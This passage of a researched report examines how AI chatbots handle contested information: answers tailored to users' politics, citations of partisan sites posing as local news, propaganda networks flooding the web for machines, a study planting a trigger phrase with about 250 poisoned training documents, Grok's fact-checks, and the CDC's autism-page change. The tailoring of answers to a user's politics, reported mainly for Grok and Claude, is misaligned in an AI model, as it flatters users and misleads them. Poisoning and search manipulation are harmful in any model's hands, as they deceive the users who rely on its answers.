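Most systems that took a position on abortion moved towards the user's view. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. No source can settle whether abortion should be legal, so the climate results are a better test of whether systems will favour a user's politics over the evidence.

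Four systems gave climate sceptics almost the same answer as everyone else. Gemma stayed close to the consensus but took a position in only 52 to 58% of its answers to sceptics. Grok's score fell from 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing to 6.78 with strong sceptics. Between 22% and 31% of Grok's answers to sceptics described warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated.

These tendencies can change when a developer releases a new version. In February 2026, Grok 3 shifted its answers on abortion towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, but by July, Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Neither group could have seen this in their own conversations, because detecting it requires comparing the answers different users received.

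## What chatbots cite and how planted material reaches them

In most of the experiments in the previous section, researchers chose the documents and gave them to the model. A chatbot with web search finds its own, so its answers also depend on which publishers block it and which try to attract it.

### One question, from search to citation

Shortly before the 2026 American midterm elections, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that the radio network NPR had asked ChatGPT which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looked like a local newspaper, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*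 (2026).

To answer a question like this, a chatbot writes one or more queries and sends them to a search engine. The results depend partly on which pages the company's crawler, a program that collects web pages, can read. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's BBC stories. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, and some companies may respect those restrictions more than others. Claude and GPT-5 still answered most questions correctly using other publishers, so users often couldn't tell that the BBC had reported the story.

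The sites in the Beacon's network explicitly allowed a long list of crawlers and presented many articles as questions and answers. Each site also had a plain-text list of its articles, which most websites don't provide.

The Beacon's code labelled its stories as news articles, but NPR could not find out who ran the site. McCann did not reply to NPR, and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement. The security firm VisionHeight linked the Beacon to 36 other sites. All 37 were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. ChatGPT could not have learned this from an article on the Beacon, but browsing the site would have shown that it covered only one candidate.

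When the model combines several pages into one answer, the pages it cites may not support every sentence. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications.

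A citation can also fail to lead back to the original source. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini named a satirical Radio France programme as its source but linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. It took another claim from a Wikipedia page, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

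A good link helps only readers who open it. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A voter who opened the Beacon would have found a site that described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan.

### Partisan sites that imitate local newspapers

Political groups were publishing imitation local newspapers before chatbots could cite them. The Tow Center's *“Pink Slime”*, titled after a common nickname for this kind of journalism, describes fake newspapers in Illinois during the 2022 midterms.

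In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of seven chatbots in *Politico*. They used election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source. A chatbot told the user that a site it cited was partisan in only one answer.

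Failing to say who is behind a site is a bigger problem than citing it. A campaign group's website can be a good source for what a candidate promises, as long as the reader knows whose website it is. In Alaska, a progressive publisher called American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. Neither site's name hinted at the group behind it. The *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated local news outlet, had reported who owned both sites before NewsGuard published its test.

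Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks had also published much more often during the period, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbots favoured Democrats.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result, because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also chose questions involving sites it already knew about, so the 48.2% figure does not estimate the rate for election questions in general. NPR's October test is a useful check because VisionHeight, not NewsGuard, identified the sites. ChatGPT cited them in 19 of its 37 answers.

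Gemini cited a partisan site in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's test but cited none of VisionHeight's sites in NPR's test, where it declined to answer seven questions. None of those sites appeared on the first page of Google's search results either. In early October, though, VisionHeight had found one there, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, and Google said it had taken "swift action" against it. Gemini's better result in NPR's test may therefore reflect Google's enforcement against this network rather than a general ability to recognise such sites.

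OpenAI told NPR that it takes action when people point out problems. NPR then ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Questions based on foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better in a test that NPR and NewsGuard published in August 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and put all 30 to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the claim.

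NPR counted an answer as a success only if it opened by challenging the false claim, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer never challenged the claim, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated it. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries rejected most of the false stories. Bing's usually did not, although Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

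The comparison set a low bar for both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passed if one useful link appeared among several misleading ones, and a chatbot could avoid complete failure by including a caveat late in its answer. An answer from Meta AI included the false claim that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating it. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links.

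The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates to the search engines, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages they found. ChatGPT, for example, pointed out that the reported signature counts for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. Yet it had presented the Beacon as ordinary news. Many people have written about Chinese state media, but the Beacon was only five weeks old when NPR ran its test.

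Identifying an outlet as propaganda doesn't always keep it out of a chatbot's answers. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that AI systems were still serving content from EU-sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

### Ordinary news questions

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of 200 news articles from extracts. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong.

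The latest large study by European public broadcasters is the EBU's, from October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, in 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. Results differed between broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, reports that DW's journalists found notable flaws in 53%.

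Each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people wouldn't do. This may have caused some of the sourcing problems by encouraging chatbots to credit a broadcaster for material they had found elsewhere. The journalists also worked for organisations that want regulators to give their news more prominence. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the study in its campaign for new rules in July 2026, although the chatbots' answers dated from May and June 2025.

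Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested newer models over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they used an AI model to write multiple-choice questions about stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions and got 88.1% right on average. On questions from a later day, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots answered without the options, as they would in normal use.

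In 71.5% of the mistakes, the chatbot had either found nothing useful or relied on a source with different details from the BBC's. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but chatbots found English pages that put the figure at 10 to 12%. Reasoning caused few of the mistakes. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

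The test marked the answer "10 to 12%" wrong because the question was based on the BBC article. That figure and the BBC's could both be defensible if they covered different years or kinds of work. A careful answer would have reported both, but a multiple-choice test cannot give credit for that.

Chatbots were also much worse at spotting small mistakes in a question than at rejecting well-known propaganda. When the researchers changed a detail to give the question a false premise, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. There is unlikely to be an article debunking a detail that a user has misremembered.

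Chatbots that cited sources more often were not always more accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

### Why the results differ

A chatbot can do badly in one audit and well in the next.

| Chatbot | Significant problem (broadcasters, mid-2025) | Wrong answer (BBC questions, February 2026) | Cited a partisan site (NewsGuard, September 2026) |
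|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 15.0% (GPT-5) | 70.8% |
| Gemini | 76% | 4.4% (3 Flash), 6.3% (3 Pro) | 41.7% |
| Claude | Not tested | 9.6% (4.5 Sonnet) | 50.0% |
| Grok | Not tested | 5.0% (Grok 4) | 29.2% |
| Copilot | 37% | Not tested | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 30% | Not tested | 54.2% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | Not tested | 37.5% |

Gemini had the worst result in the broadcasters' study and the best in the Stanford one. Google had released newer models between the two studies, but the studies also counted different things as errors. The broadcasters found poor sourcing in 72% of Gemini's answers, whereas Suzgun and colleagues, in the Stanford study, gave full credit for a correct answer with no source.

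The choice of questions also affects the results. In the EBU study, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Some differences between chatbots are too small to mean much. NewsGuard collected 24 answers from each chatbot, and Meta AI and Grok were only two answers apart.

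Results for Grok have varied widely between tests that set different tasks and used different versions of the model. In the Columbia Journalism Review test, which involved identifying articles from extracts, Grok 3 got 94% of answers wrong. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes a test of 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election in which Grok had the lowest rate of inaccurate answers, 8.97%, against an average of 44.4%.

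A change in how often chatbots decline to answer can look like a change in accuracy. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* cites NewsGuard's finding that the share of answers repeating false claims nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. But between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of NewsGuard's questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim, so the increase doesn't show that the models got worse at recognising false claims.

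Weak sourcing is the best-supported finding, because the Columbia, EBU and Stanford researchers used different methods and all found it. Two tests with different sites found that ChatGPT uses imitation local news. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found failure rates on state propaganda similar to those in NPR and NewsGuard's test. No ranking of the chatbots has been similarly confirmed across tests.

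### Flooding the web for machines

Planted text can reach a chatbot through its search results or its training data. Getting into the search results can take very little work. According to Gadget Review, one journalist wrote a blog post claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater, and within 24 hours Google's AI search was repeating the claim as fact. The post filled a data void, a subject that hardly anyone else had written about.

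The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which has no connection to the Soviet newspaper, is a much larger operation, with about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, although few people visited its sites. NewsGuard concluded that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Lawfare makes a similar argument about state propaganda more generally.

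NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claims. NewsGuard had found a similar rate in 2024 with false stories from 167 Russian-linked sites posing as local news outlets. These results were good evidence that the stories could reach users, but much weaker evidence that the flood of articles was responsible, because other pro-Russian sites and social media accounts had spread the same stories. Also, a third of the 2025 prompts imitated someone trying to produce disinformation.

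A small academic audit later in 2025 found that 5% of chatbot answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning. The researchers thought the main risk was a shortage of reliable articles on little-reported subjects, rather than foreign manipulation. Wack's working paper supports part of this explanation. According to NPR, it found that AI tools made more mistakes when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The two explanations are compatible, because a propaganda network can fill that gap with its own articles.

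It is harder to show that the network has changed what models learn in training, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a false story came from a search result or from the model's weights. Repetition could help the network through both search and training, since repeated claims strongly influenced some models in the controlled tests.

The best evidence that state media can influence training comes from China. In a study published in *Nature*, researchers asked models the same questions about China's government in Chinese and in English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive. They found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Those governments can restrict competing accounts in their own languages, which the Pravda network can't do in English.

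A flood of articles may not be necessary. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 documents could teach models of several sizes to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. But almost nothing else in the training text used that phrase, whereas a false story about Ukraine competes with accurate reporting. Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may also greatly improve its answers on these subjects.

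### Asking Grok whether a post is true

X users often tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand analysed almost 1.7 million such requests to Grok and a similar Perplexity account, made between February and September 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of these cases, one rated the claim true and the other false.

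The researchers also compared the chatbots' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. When the researchers used Grok through its developer service instead of its account on X, it agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another. Some of Grok's shortfall may therefore come from how the company set up the account on X.

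In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When people knew which chatbot had written the check, responses to Grok split along party lines, but responses to Perplexity did not. A familiar chatbot can therefore acquire a political reputation, much as fact-checkers did on Facebook.

A chatbot's fact-check can do harm when it is wrong or uncertain. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues reported in 2024 that an earlier version of ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not, on average, help people tell true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that it had wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its answer was uncertain.

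People often want claims checked during breaking news, when reliable reports are scarce. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok gave conflicting replies about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, sometimes within the same minute. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise its sources because the second answer is usually better, but someone reading a thread on X may see only the first answer.

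## When the official source changes its answer

A chatbot answering questions about vaccines rarely faces the shortage of reliable reports that makes breaking news difficult. For years it could have relied on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as doctors did. In *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked*, the physician Lynn Webster recalls telling parents that vaccines don't cause autism and pointing them to a CDC fact sheet. On 19 November 2025, the CDC changed its answer on whether vaccines cause autism.

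### A heading with an asterisk

Until then, the CDC's page had stated that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The new page said the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The CDC also removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

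The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page, but with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, had cast a critical vote to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine campaigner, as health secretary, and Kennedy had promised him that such statements would stay. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) pointed out that other pages run by the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still reported that studies showed no link.

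Kennedy's Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees the CDC. HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science" but did not answer questions about who was involved, according to Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link*. Kennedy later told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

### What a study can rule out

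The new page was right on one narrow point, that researchers have not tested each of the seven vaccines American babies receive before their first birthday separately for a link with autism. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* explains that researchers instead tested the specific causes critics proposed, which were the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, a mercury-based preservative, the aluminium added to strengthen the immune response, and the number of vaccines given. The studies repeatedly found no link.

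A study can't completely rule out an effect, but it can limit how large the effect could be. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Hviid, Hansen and colleagues followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, about 1% of whom were diagnosed with autism. They compared diagnosis rates in children who had and had not received the MMR vaccine, adjusting for differences such as sex, birth year and whether a sibling had autism. The vaccinated children's rate was 0.93 times that of the unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02, according to *Further Evidence of MMR Vaccine Safety* (2019).

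The interval includes 1, so the study found no clear difference. Its upper end would mean a 2% higher rate among vaccinated children, or roughly two extra cases per 10,000 children if about 100 per 10,000 are diagnosed. A larger study could lower this limit, but no study could reduce it to exactly zero. The psychiatry professor David Mandell told FactCheck.org that, by the CDC page's standard, nobody has shown that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism either.

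On its page, the CDC objected that researchers in the MMR studies only observed children and did not assign them to groups at random. Researchers can't ethically run a randomised trial, because it would mean withholding a vaccine known to prevent a dangerous disease. The CDC also suggested that Danish data might not apply to Americans, but studies in the United States and other countries agree with the Danish result.

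A Danish study of aluminium, published in July 2025, is more relevant to the vaccines given to babies, because children normally get the MMR vaccine after their first birthday. The study covered more than 1.2 million children and found no association between aluminium and autism. The CDC page instead highlighted results from two of the paper's 15 supplementary figures and tables. The paper's secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of them would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect.

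As evidence of a link, the page cited a 2014 study that compared autism trends with the amount of aluminium in recommended vaccines. That method can't show whether the children who received more aluminium were the ones who developed autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and none of them gives a reason to change the answer Webster used to give. In December 2025 a World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee reviewed the research again and also found no link.

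The CDC page also cited a 2010 study that reported threefold higher odds of autism among boys vaccinated against hepatitis B in their first month. The journal retracted the study in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* reports that the study had only 31 autism cases and that the journal found its conclusion overstated. The researchers disagreed with the retraction, but said they had never meant the study to be the final word. The CDC page still cited the study two months after the retraction, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

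### Two vaccine schedules

The dispute soon affected which vaccines doctors offer. In June 2025 Kennedy had dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, citing conflicts of interest, and chosen replacements. In December the new committee stopped recommending hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. The 2010 study had appeared in presentations at two of the committee's meetings. Until January 2026 the CDC recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases. It then cut the list to 11. For others, such as rotavirus and flu, it told parents to decide with a doctor.

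The AAP published its own schedule the same month and kept most of the earlier recommendations. Its dispute with HHS was already in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the CDC's new schedule and the appointments of most of the new committee members. The judge found that the government had probably broken the law in making the changes.

The White House had already fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in 2025, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. She had clashed with Kennedy over vaccine policy (Aboulenein, 2026, *Senator backs Trump CDC pick Schwartz, boosting path to confirmation*). In July 2026 the CDC edited its autism page again, adding that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism. Cassidy called the edit an act of good faith and agreed to support the next nominee, Erica Schwartz. But the page still described the claim "vaccines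 do not cause autism" as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*).

On 10 August President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines. He publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, although the order did not mention autism directly. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that the White House did not answer questions about what research had informed his view. Kennedy's research into the causes of autism had missed its deadline.

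Some states and doctors have turned to other sources. *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) reports that California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in 2025 to issue joint vaccine advice, and that some paediatricians now direct patients to other websites, including their own. Scientists also set up the Vaccine Integrity Project in April 2025, according to IFLScience. The project is based at the same University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, so the two are not independent of each other.

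The health research organisation KFF found that 63% of Americans trusted the CDC for vaccine information in September 2023, 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. Most of that drop came before the autism page changed. Some people distrust the CDC because of Kennedy and others because of the pandemic, so a chatbot can't use these figures to decide which of the agency's statements to doubt.

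### What ChatGPT told parents

In October 2026, during a large measles outbreak in Pennsylvania, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania informally tested ChatGPT. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine, cited the CDC for the standard two doses, and said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. ChatGPT therefore relied on the CDC for the schedule without adopting the agency's new position on autism.

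The testers then asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine. ChatGPT wrote that it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it did not list any. Leaving out the papers avoided spreading a retracted study, but gave a sceptical parent nothing to check.

This test covered one chatbot, and its subject was fairly easy because the CDC and the AAP still agreed on two doses of measles vaccine. A question about hepatitis B vaccine at birth would better test how a chatbot handles a conflict between them.

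### Four rules for a chatbot

A developer could give a chatbot one of four rules for handling such a conflict. The table applies each rule to the autism question after the CDC's change and to the question of airborne COVID-19 in late March 2020, when the WHO was telling the public the virus was not airborne.

| Rule | Do vaccines cause autism? | Is COVID-19 airborne? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the designated official body | "Not ruled out", if the body is the CDC | "No", if the body is the WHO |
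| Follow the majority of independent expert bodies | "No" | Probably "no", since most bodies stressed droplets |
| Judge the studies directly | "No", if the system weighs all the research | "Possibly" |
| Report the disagreement with provenance | Both positions, with who ordered the CDC's change | The WHO's denial and the evidence against it |

Following an official body is the easiest rule to state, and outsiders can easily check whether a chatbot obeys it. It works well when the agency employs good scientists and lets them write the answers. But a chatbot that followed the CDC would have reversed its answer on autism overnight, without any new study finding a link. It would also have had to choose between the page's heading, the text below it and the agency's other pages. A chatbot that followed the WHO instead would have been right about autism but wrong about airborne spread. Under YouTube's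 current policy, which names only the local health authority, the answer in the United States would depend on who runs HHS.

Most expert bodies give the right answer on autism. The Hill (2025) reported that the American Medical Association and the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials rejected the CDC's change. NFID (2025), an American infectious disease foundation, and other groups wrote jointly to Cassidy's committee to ask for the page to reflect the scientific consensus again. These organisations read the same studies, and some had long relied on the CDC, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. The WHO's review and the Danish research count for more because Kennedy's department does not control them. However, most health bodies shared the WHO's mistake in early 2020.

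A chatbot that follows the majority also needs a way to decide which bodies to count. The American College of Pediatricians sounds as official as the American Academy of Pediatrics, but it is a much smaller conservative group that broke away from the academy in 2002. A model that relies on the kind of name a source has, as the models Schuster and colleagues tested did, could give the two groups equal weight.

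Judging the studies directly gives defensible answers to both questions. A careful reader of the research available in March 2020 could have concluded that airborne spread was possible but unproven. The risk is that one bad study will look convincing, and Pradhan and Goley showed that even impossible statistics can influence a model. The hepatitis B study carried no retraction notice for 16 years. A French study of 36 patients reported in March 2020 that the anti-malarial drug hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus, and its journal did not retract it until December 2024. A chatbot that put too much weight on single new studies might have been right about airborne spread but wrong about hydroxychloroquine.

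Reporting the disagreement would have worked best in March 2020, when the question was open. On autism, it can make a settled question look open. "The CDC says a link has not been ruled out, but paediatricians disagree" is accurate, but it suggests that the two sides have similarly strong evidence. Anyone who gained control of one respected institution could create that impression. It helps to add that Kennedy ordered the change, but a parent given only a list of positions still has to choose between experts, like Goldman's novice.

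A better rule would combine the last two and describe each position in proportion to the evidence for it, much as Wikipedia's due weight rule does for published views. On autism, the chatbot could answer: "Large studies in several countries have found no link. Since November 2025 the CDC's website has said a link has not been ruled out. The health secretary ordered that change, and the CDC presented no new study that found a link." The chatbot would then check its own reading of the studies against the positions of other expert bodies.

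In March 2020, a chatbot following the same approach would have given a less confident answer: "The WHO says the virus is not airborne, but a laboratory study suggests it could be, and some scientists think it is." It could have added that opening a window has little downside. When the evidence is unsettled, the potential harm of being wrong is a reason to suggest a precaution like that, but not to recommend an unproven drug.

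### What the policy is

Whether the CDC recommends a vaccine is a different question from whether the vaccine is safe. The CDC is the right source for its own recommendations, even if its scientists had no part in them. Parents may need to know the recommendations whatever the evidence shows, because they can affect what insurers cover and what clinics offer.

A question such as "Is hepatitis B vaccine recommended at birth?" doesn't specify whose recommendation is meant. A good answer would give the CDC's and the AAP's recommendations separately, with their dates, and mention whether a court has suspended either one. In April 2026, a chatbot that relied on January's announcement would have described a schedule that the judge had put on hold. An agency's website may also lag behind a court ruling, so the chatbot should check the ruling too.

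### Signs of capture

Goldman's likelihood ratio helps explain what an agency loses when it is captured. Suppose an honest agency would announce a link between a vaccine and a disease with a probability of 0.9 if the link were real and 0.1 if it were not. Its announcement then multiplies the odds of a link by 9. If a minister has decided to announce the link whatever the evidence shows, both probabilities are 1, so the announcement multiplies the odds by 1 and is no evidence for or against the link.

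Daniel Jernigan, who resigned from the CDC in August 2025, accused Kennedy of "decision-based evidence making", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A chatbot can't see why officials made a decision, and it can't simply assume that an agency is captured because it disagrees with the agency's conclusion. But it can look for signs that don't depend on knowing the right answer:

- **A reversal without new evidence.** The CDC changed its position on autism without presenting a new study that found a link.
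- **The removal of people who would normally check the work.** Kennedy replaced the whole advisory committee. Debra Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, told CIDRAP News that the agency's scientists had no part in changing the page. Kennedy also hired several longtime anti-vaccine activists to review vaccine safety, according to the autism researcher Helen Tager-Flusberg in KFF Health News.
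- **Missing or selective citations.** The page used a few results from the aluminium study against its main finding and kept citing a retracted paper.
- **Wording that follows a political bargain.** The asterisk came from one agreement with a senator, and the July 2026 edit helped to win the same senator's support for a nominee.
- **Pressure on outside publishers.** Kennedy called for the retraction of the aluminium study, a rare move for an American public official, as Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted* explains. The journal refused. He also questioned the retraction of the hepatitis B study, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *RFK Jr. questions retraction of study linking autism and vaccines*.

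Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A new government may replace advisers for good reasons, and scientists sometimes ignore inconvenient results. Kennedy's supporters would say his dismissals ended an earlier capture by drug companies, so a fair test must also cover the old CDC. The Danish MMR study received some funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company, though not one that makes the MMR vaccine. Drug companies could have influenced the old CDC, but that would not easily explain why studies in seven countries reached the same result.

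The WHO's mistake about airborne spread looks different. A shortage of protective equipment may have influenced its message, but it changed its position as evidence accumulated. An agency can be badly wrong without being captured, so the absence of these signs doesn't guarantee that its answer is right. When several of the signs appear together, a chatbot should give the agency's statements less weight and look harder at evidence the agency doesn't control.

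### A company against a public agency

The strongest objection to letting a chatbot contradict the CDC is about legitimacy. Voters elected the president who chose Kennedy, and the Senate confirmed him. A senator got the CDC to edit its page, and a judge suspended its vaccine schedule. These checks were slow and incomplete, but users have no comparable way to check a company that trains a chatbot. The company may also have its own interests, such as selling services to drug companies or avoiding regulation.

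The number of users makes this worse. A doctor who wrongly rejects official advice may mislead a few hundred patients, but a popular chatbot can repeat one mistake to millions of people before anyone notices. About one in three American adults now use chatbots to look for health information. A model allowed to contradict captured agencies may also contradict honest ones by mistake. A developer that distrusted public health officials in 2020 could have used the same permission to have its model promote hydroxychloroquine.

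But a developer that tells its model to defer is still responsible, because it chooses which body to follow and whether to keep following it, as Meta did when it relied on health authorities during the pandemic. An election gives officials the right to set vaccine policy, but it can't change whether vaccines cause autism. Alison Singer, who runs the Autism Science Foundation, told CIDRAP News that "the facts don't change because the administration does". A chatbot that reports the CDC's position and explains why the evidence contradicts it doesn't take power away from the CDC, which can still set its vaccine schedule and publish its page.

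This reply justifies disagreeing with an agency, but it doesn't make a chatbot's mistakes less widespread. The more people rely on a chatbot, the stronger the evidence it should need before it contradicts an agency. On autism the evidence is strong enough, because there are large studies from several countries and expert bodies outside the American government agree with them. In March 2020 the evidence for airborne spread was not yet that strong, so a chatbot would have been right to report the disagreement without declaring the WHO wrong. In both cases it should name the studies it relies on, so a doctor or a sceptical parent can check whether they support the answer.

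## AI reference works built on a fixed choice of sources

A developer can decide in advance which sources its system may use, or who picks them, instead of weighing the CDC against the paediatricians in every answer. An AI model writes Grokipedia's encyclopedia articles from sources it finds itself. NewsGuard AI answers news questions only from publishers that one company's staff have approved. America.gov, the US government's chatbot, answers only from official websites.

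### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk thought Wikipedia was too liberal, but he started from its text, which its licence lets anyone reuse. According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), Musk said programmers had told the model, Grok, to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Shortly before the launch, he had described Grok labelling each statement on a page true, partly true or false, looking for what was missing, and rewriting the page.

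Grok can change the length it gives for a bridge if it calculates that the published figure is wrong, a judgement that Wikipedia's rules don't allow its editors to make. xAI has not published a list of source ratings that would limit what Grok may cite.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared almost all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia within weeks of the launch. Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but a lot of the text closely followed Wikipedia's, even in articles without a notice crediting it. Articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed from Wikipedia's more than others did. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors had rated "generally unreliable" or blacklisted. Its citations included dozens to sites such as Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Stormfront, whose Holocaust-denial page had once topped Google's results.

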